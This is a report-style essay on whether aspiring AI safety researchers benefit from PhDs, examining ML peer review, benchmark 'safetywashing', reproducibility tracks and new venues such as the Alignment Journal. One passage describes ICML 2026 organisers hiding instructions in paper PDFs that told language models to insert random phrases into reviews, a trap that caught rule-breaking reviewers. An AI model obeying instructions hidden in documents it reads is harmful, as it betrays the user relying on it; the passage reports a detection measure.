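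Gleave agrees with much of this. He says some groups overlook it when nobody can reproduce their results, and he advises applicants to read a supervisor's papers closely and ask the supervisor's students hard questions. But he thinks even a mediocre PhD teaches habits such as comparing a method with a baseline, repeating runs and reporting confidence intervals. He finds these habits "remarkably often missing" from the work of safety researchers who have had neither a PhD nor close mentoring.

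Suppose the student's lie detector catches 90 of 100 lies. A baseline is a simpler method to compare it with, such as asking the model whether it just lied. If that catches 89, her detector adds almost nothing. Training also involves random choices, so she should repeat it with different random starting points, known as seeds. If five runs catch 90, 81, 88, 79 and 84 lies, the first result was partly luck. A confidence interval shows how uncertain a score is. With 100 test cases, a score of 90% is compatible with a true rate of about 83% to 95%, so a later version that scores 95% may be no better.

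None of this takes five years to learn, and a good manager could teach it in a few months. Gleave's reply is strongest against Habryka's claim that almost any other job would be better, since most jobs wouldn't teach it at all. Gleave also says most people he has seen work under flawed supervisors became fine researchers, though he acknowledges universities may have selected people who would have done well anyway.

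### How safety researchers trained

Nobody appears to have published a current count of how many safety researchers have a PhD or what the rest did instead. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists researchers by organisation and topic, including 29 at the interpretability company Goodfire. An older informal count, based mostly on websites and LinkedIn profiles, found that one in eight research staff at Redwood Research had at least started a PhD, compared with five in eleven at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and half at the Alignment Research Center. These were small organisations, and the figures are out of date.

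Gleave's impression is that most research leads at AI companies have PhDs. Others in the discussion pointed out that OpenAI and Anthropic often hire researchers without one, and an OpenAI employee described being hired without an undergraduate degree after publishing papers with little mentorship. One commenter called academia the only system that could produce good researchers in large numbers over the next few years. Another offered to bet that AI companies would train many more alignment researchers than universities.

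MATS Research, which runs a fellowship that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025. The interviewees trusted a recommendation from a safety researcher they knew more than credentials, interviews or even publications. Ordinary academic references meant little to them because, as one put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant".

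These interviews support Gleave's view of which skill is scarce. Employers found research taste perhaps the hardest skill to develop, and most of the technical organisations expected people who create new research directions to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over routine experiments. Some also said that three months, the usual length of a fellowship project, is often too short to tell who can work independently. But the interviews don't show that a PhD is the best way to acquire taste, and they suggest that conference acceptances matter less in job applications than many students fear. MATS Research summarised impressions and didn't count answers. It also runs a fellowship, so it has an interest in finding that fellowships play a crucial part in hiring.

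### Is there enough time?

Gleave thinks it takes around five years to become a research lead, so the plan looks poor if AI will transform the world within five years and much better if there are ten. A reader objected that someone who expects transformative AI within ten years should also allow for its arrival next year, in which case five years of preparation would be wasted. Another reader replied that research needn't be useful in every possible future, and that a PhD could be worthwhile if it made someone's research three times as good but left them half as long to do it.

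Which of them is right depends on how much time is left for useful research and how much a PhD would raise a researcher's output. Suppose the time left has a half-life of H years, so that the chance that it lasts at least t years is 2^(−t/H). Someone who does a five-year PhD first, and produces nothing useful during it, can expect only 2^(−5/H) of the total output she could expect if she started now and worked at the same steady rate. To break even, the PhD must multiply her later output by 2^(5/H).

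If she does useful research during the PhD at a fraction f of her normal rate, the PhD only has to multiply her later output by f + (1 − f) × 2^(5/H). The last column of the table uses f = 0.5.

| Half-life of the time left | Chance that any is left after five years | Multiplier needed if the PhD yields nothing useful | Multiplier needed at half the normal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 71% | 1.4 | 1.2 |
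| 5 years | 50% | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 2 years | 18% | 5.7 | 3.3 |

A threefold improvement would therefore justify even an otherwise useless PhD if the half-life is longer than about 3.2 years. If the half-life is two years, the same improvement would not be enough, even if the student still worked at half her normal rate during the PhD.

The calculation favors the PhD by assuming that someone who takes a job instead never gets better at research. The multiplier needs to account for what she would have learned at work. The calculation also assumes that research is equally valuable whenever she does it, although early results may be worth more because other people can build on them.

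Her research topic during the degree matters a great deal. If the half-life is two years, a student who spends her PhD on an unrelated subject needs a 5.7-fold improvement, but one who works on safety throughout, at 80% of the rate she would manage in a job, needs less than a twofold improvement. Some supervisors will allow that, though not all. According to *David Krueger on AI Alignment in Academia and Coordination*, Krueger had no alignment agenda of his own and tried to help his seven PhD students pursue theirs.

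## What the evidence shows on the points in dispute

Most of the arguments so far, on both sides, rest on personal experience. Researchers have also run experiments and counted papers, but nearly always to study science or machine learning in general, so applying their results to AI safety involves some guesswork.

### Do publication rewards steer people away from risky or useful work?

Critics say that academics avoid risky projects, and an experiment on grant funding suggests that academics have reason to. Boudreau and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned evaluators to research proposals, so harsh evaluators were no more likely than others to get the most unusual ones. Highly novel proposals received lower scores. But in a study of 139 Austrian grant proposals, Machado (2026) found that human evaluators were more likely to select those that people had rated as more novel. GPT-4o, an old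 OpenAI model, showed no such preference.

*Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites both studies, whose findings may not conflict. Evaluators could like a little novelty and distrust a lot of it, or they could call a proposal novel because they already like it. A penalty on novel proposals would, if anything, count against Byrnes's view that reviewers want too much novelty, but neither study covered papers.

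Liu and colleagues add a mathematical model of how authors and reviewers could push each other into bad habits. In the model, authors choose between safe papers designed to get accepted and exploratory ones. Reviewers choose between careful reviews and hurried ones that rely on superficial signs of quality.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an acceptance is worth 10 units to an author and an exploratory paper takes extra effort equivalent to 1 unit compared with a safe one. Suppose also that careful reviewers accept exploratory papers 20 percentage points more often than safe ones, while hurried reviewers accept them 20 points less often. If a share y of reviews is hurried, the expected gain from choosing an exploratory paper is 10 × (0.2 − 0.4y) units before subtracting the extra effort. This gain exceeds the extra effort only when y is below a quarter, so authors can do better with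 safe papers even when most reviews are careful.

Reviewers' choices also depend on what authors do. Safe papers are quick to produce, so when more authors write them, there is more to review and hurrying saves more time. If authors and reviewers influence each other strongly enough, the field can settle into either of two stable patterns: exploratory research with careful reviews, or safe papers with hurried ones. In the bad pattern, anyone who switches alone is worse off. A small reform may therefore have no lasting effect, while a larger one could work even if it were temporary, as long as it continued until enough people had changed their habits. But Liu and colleagues chose their model's inputs for illustration and had no data of their own, so the model isn't evidence of which pattern machine learning is in.

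Researchers in a neighbouring field have given more direct testimony. *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research* (Majumdar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews, held between March and August 2025, with 26 researchers who work on AI for groups such as homeless people and subsistence farmers. One said that a doctoral student on such a project might spend months on engineering with no clear route to a paper, while other students published about three a year. Another had found no venue for this work early on and had to "smuggle it in" by writing a methods paper, with technical improvements that weren't much use, and presenting the real project as an application. One of the paper's authors had put trivial theorems into papers to satisfy reviewers.

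These people were describing what they had done, which is better evidence than an argument about what incentives might tempt someone to do. But Majumdar and colleagues recruited researchers who had published on the subject, so they would have missed anyone who gave up on it, and they quote only four of the 26 when discussing academic incentives. The researcher who smuggled the project in did carry it out. So the interviews are better evidence that incentives waste researchers' time than that incentives drive researchers away. Much safety research doesn't require months in the field, so it may suffer less. But a student who wants an AI company to adopt her safeguard could face the same unrewarded engineering.

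### Does published safety work mainly make AI more capable?

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether the models that score well on safety benchmarks are simply the more capable ones. They took the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning, and put them on the same scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted sum of these scores that varies most across models. If z_ij is model i's rescaled score on test j, and w_j is that test's weight, the model's capability score is C_i = Σ_j w_j z_ij. This score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the test results.

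Next they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely each safety ranking matched the capability ranking. A correlation of 100% means the same order and −100% means the reverse. On every safety benchmark, a higher score meant a safer model.

| What the benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Answering hard questions, used in research on supervising stronger models | QuALITY | 89% |
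| The same | GPQA | 78% |
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 79% |
| Avoiding stereotypes when a question is ambiguous | BBQ (ambiguous) | −37% |
| Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −50% |
| Not repeating the user's own opinion back | Sycophancy | −67% |

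The capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, so TruthfulQA was more closely correlated with general capability than those tests typically were with each other. A company could raise its TruthfulQA score just by training a bigger model, then advertise the result as safety progress. That approach wouldn't work for sycophancy, which got worse as models became more capable.

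The choice of measure can matter as much as the topic. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when its confidence is 70%. The language models' calibration had only a 20% correlation with their accuracy on one standard measure, but a 95.5% correlation on the Brier score, because that score also rewards a model for getting more answers right. The Brier score can still be a fair way to compare two calibration methods on the same model.

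Ren and colleagues compared different models, so a high correlation between safety and capability scores doesn't prove that a particular safety method merely adds capability. GPQA, for example, consists of very hard science questions, so better models answer more of them correctly. But an experiment on supervision should measure how much more often non-experts reach the right answer with a given method than without it, and the correlation isn't relevant to that. Ren and colleagues reply that researchers have tended to use such datasets to improve question answering in general.

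"Safetywashing" didn't compare researchers who needed conference acceptances with researchers who didn't, so it can't show that conferences caused the correlations it found between safety and capability benchmarks. One of its observations points against that explanation. Research on supervising stronger models had some of the highest correlations, yet it was popular with researchers from the effective altruism movement at Google DeepMind and Anthropic and attracted little interest from the wider field. Those researchers apparently chose benchmarks that track capabilities without pressure from conference reviewers. The models in the study are also long out of date, and nobody appears to have repeated the calculation with current ones.

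Conferences don't keep safety research out, though they may still distort it. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 at ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. The share on safety rose from 0.5% to 6.4%, or from about 35 papers a year to about 1,290. Some of that growth probably reflects the arrival of powerful language models, since they counted only work on "highly capable systems" as safety.

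Their main concern was how rarely this work deals with harm to Black people, but they also found that 94% of the safety papers they sampled rely on automated metrics. This fits the critics' claim that reviewers reward what they can easily check. Relying on such metrics doesn't make a paper capability research, because the rate at which a model refuses dangerous requests is an automated metric too. Since the sample contains only accepted papers, it can't show whether reviewers rejected other kinds of safety work or researchers never submitted any.

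### How much does a review decision tell anyone?

In the NeurIPS experiments, two committees reviewed the same papers, and the second rejected about half of those the first had accepted. If both had accepted a quarter of the papers at random, the second would have rejected about three-quarters of the first's choices. Reviewers therefore did better than chance, but a single decision is weak evidence of a paper's quality.

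Kim and colleagues tested whether letting reviewers use language models changes the outcome of peer review. At ICML 2026, authors agreed that reviewers of 16,877 papers could use a language model for limited help, such as understanding the paper or polishing the review. The organisers randomly moved 1,686 of these papers to reviewers who weren't allowed to use one. They accepted 27.0% of the moved papers and 26.5% of the others, and average scores were nearly identical.

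So the ban made reviewers neither harsher nor kinder on average. The two groups might still have chosen different papers, since two committees can each accept 27% and disagree about most of them. Many reviewers also broke the rules. In an anonymous survey that about 7% of reviewers answered, 22.5% of respondents under the ban admitted using a language model, and 36.5% of those with limited permission admitted a forbidden use. The organisers had hidden instructions in the banned group's PDFs for a language model to put two random phrases into the review. They caught 398 reviewers who were also authors and rejected 497 of their papers. Because of this cheating, the two groups differed less in their use of language models than the organisers intended, and the experiment may understate how language models affect reviews.

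People who defend peer review care more about whether reviewers catch mistakes. Kim and colleagues cite an earlier experiment at a major machine learning conference in which only one of 79 reviews identified a flaw the experimenters had inserted. This weakens the argument that forum researchers need conference reviewers to find their errors. But nobody seems to have run the same experiment on forum posts, and forum readers might do no better.

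Conferences also have no good way to correct mistakes later. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that conferences publish refutations as separate papers. It describes a privacy paper that won an award at ICML 2022, after which other researchers reported that its method protected privacy no better than a naive alternative. In 2023, ICML gave an award to a paper whose main contribution, according to one critic, was already eight years old.

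Another of their examples concerns alignment. An influential 2020 OpenAI paper on teaching models to summarise text from human feedback gave a formula for how far a model's behaviour shifts when it writes several answers and keeps the best. Other researchers used the formula to study what happens when a system optimises too hard for an imperfect measure of human approval. The formula turned out to give only an upper bound on that shift, and Schaeffer and colleagues know of nobody who has checked how this changes the earlier results.

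Schaeffer and colleagues also give examples of how little credit such corrections earn. One researcher found that a new training method had looked good partly because its inventors had badly tuned the method they compared it with. He said the field wouldn't value a paper about this, and left the finding on Twitter. Another critique, published in a peer-reviewed online journal, got 2% as many citations as the paper it criticised. Schaeffer and colleagues picked these cases and wrote some of the other refutations they discuss, so their list isn't a reliable basis for estimating how common serious errors are. They also admit that each story probably has another side. Still, an award from a leading conference evidently doesn't guarantee that a paper is right.

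This year NeurIPS adopted part of the idea. According to NeurIPS's *MLRC 2026*, a yearly challenge to reproduce published results, begun as a small experiment in 2018, is now an official track of the conference. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* welcomes both successful and failed replications, so safety researchers who check other people's methods now have a place to present their results. But a paper must first be accepted by TMLR, and it must concern work published since 2025, which rules out a paper about the OpenAI formula itself.

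### Can researchers change the venues instead of leaving them?

In March 2026, MacKinlay and Riedel announced a journal for work that needs more scrutiny than a blog post gets but is unlikely to get into an ML conference, for instance because it doesn't improve a benchmark score (*An alignment journal coming soon*). The Alignment Journal opened for submissions in October. Its founders think conferences overemphasise short-term capabilities at the expense of long-term understanding, and that conference reviewers are rushed and poorly motivated. They give these views as their reason for starting the journal but haven't tested them. They concede that the effects of chasing benchmark scores are contentious even within machine learning.

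Authors can submit a preprint at any time and in any format, and the journal pays reviewers. In April, Riedel, MacKinlay and colleagues suggested in *An Alignment Journal* a rate of $100 plus $20 a page, doubled for an excellent review. Reviewers would get another $100 for each week they finish ahead of a four-week deadline, so a standard review of a 20-page paper that arrived a week early would earn $600. For each accepted paper, a reviewer would also get $300 to write a public summary of its strengths, weaknesses and likely readers. Authors who find the summary unacceptable may withdraw the paper.

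The founders consider about $3,000 per paper a reasonable price for this. A small journal can afford that with philanthropic money, but paying it for every submission to this year's NeurIPS would cost about $92 million.

Riedel and colleagues had already tried a cheaper version for the proceedings of ODYSSEY, a 2025 alignment conference. They offered $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one and $100 for a summary, which came to about $850 a paper. The first reviews arrived promptly and the summaries caused very little conflict, but reviewers were slow to answer authors afterwards. Riedel and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of the money from that of the conference's deadlines. When they wrote, they hadn't yet paid or surveyed the reviewers, and they had no unpaid group for comparison. The trial therefore shows that paid review is workable, but not that it made the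 reviews any better.

The journal's editors also have strong preferences. They want claims whose importance would survive "the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark", such as theorems or precise conceptual arguments. They don't strictly require novelty, and they invite refutations and failed attempts to formalise an idea. But they decline benchmark papers without review, as well as model evaluations that offer no theoretical or conceptual advance, so the student with the lie detector would probably do better at ICLR. In March the founders had no plans to publish replications of experiments. The journal was built to escape one set of academic pressures, but it still has to look respectable to academics. When a reader asked about very speculative philosophy, the founders worried that even a slight appearance of softness could hurt a new journal.

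In late October the journal's homepage listed four papers under review and no published papers. Three of the nine reviewer places for those four papers were filled. The founders have promised to publish figures on turnaround times, reviewers' workload and authors' satisfaction. Nobody can say much about whether the journal works until those figures are out and a hiring committee has had to decide how much weight to give an acceptance there.

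Large conferences can also improve their reviews without paying for them. Kim and colleagues describe a randomised study of more than 20,000 reviews at ICLR 2025, in which some reviewers received automated comments on their reviews. Of those reviewers, 27% made revisions, and assessors who didn't know which version they were reading found the revised reviews more informative. Better reviews don't necessarily change what authors choose to work on, though.

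NeurIPS (2026) has tried to change that more directly by asking main-track authors to choose one of five contribution types for each paper: general, theory, use-inspired (work for a specific real-world need), concept and feasibility, or negative results. Reviewers fill in the same form for every paper but interpret the criteria differently for each type. Under the reviewing guidelines, they should not penalise a theory paper for having no experiments. That might have helped the 2020 paper by Shah, Russell and colleagues that a reviewer faulted for its lack of computational results. The concept and feasibility type is for ideas too large to validate in one paper, and much foundational alignment research would seem to fit.

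The new paper types are harder to qualify for than they sound. A concept paper must be highly original, and its claims must be strongly supported. A negative result must contradict a widely held belief, so a paper that carefully shows that an unpopular safety method doesn't work wouldn't qualify. One of the organisers' examples of a concept paper, on a type of neural network called a capsule network, got into NeurIPS in 2017 without any special category. NeurIPS also kept the same timetable, with a single deadline of 6 May and decisions twenty weeks later. It would be useful to compare each type's acceptance rate with how similar papers did before, but NeurIPS doesn't appear to have published those rates.

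The Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026) has gone further on timing. It publishes the papers of a conference on reinforcement learning (training AI systems by trial and error), and until this year it took submissions once a year. On 29 October its editors announced that authors could submit at any time. They argued that a single deadline forces them to assign whichever reviewers are available instead of waiting for experts, and to decide on every paper at once even if some need more discussion. They aim to decide within eight weeks, compared with just under twelve at ICLR, but don't guarantee it. TMLR already accepts papers all year and supplied 64 of the 88 journal papers at NeurIPS this month, so a journal with year-round submissions can earn some recognition.

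After five weeks there are no results to judge. Deadlines haven't entirely gone, because authors who want to present at the 2027 conference will need an acceptance by about May. The editors warn that they may fall behind if everyone submits eight to ten weeks before the cut-off.
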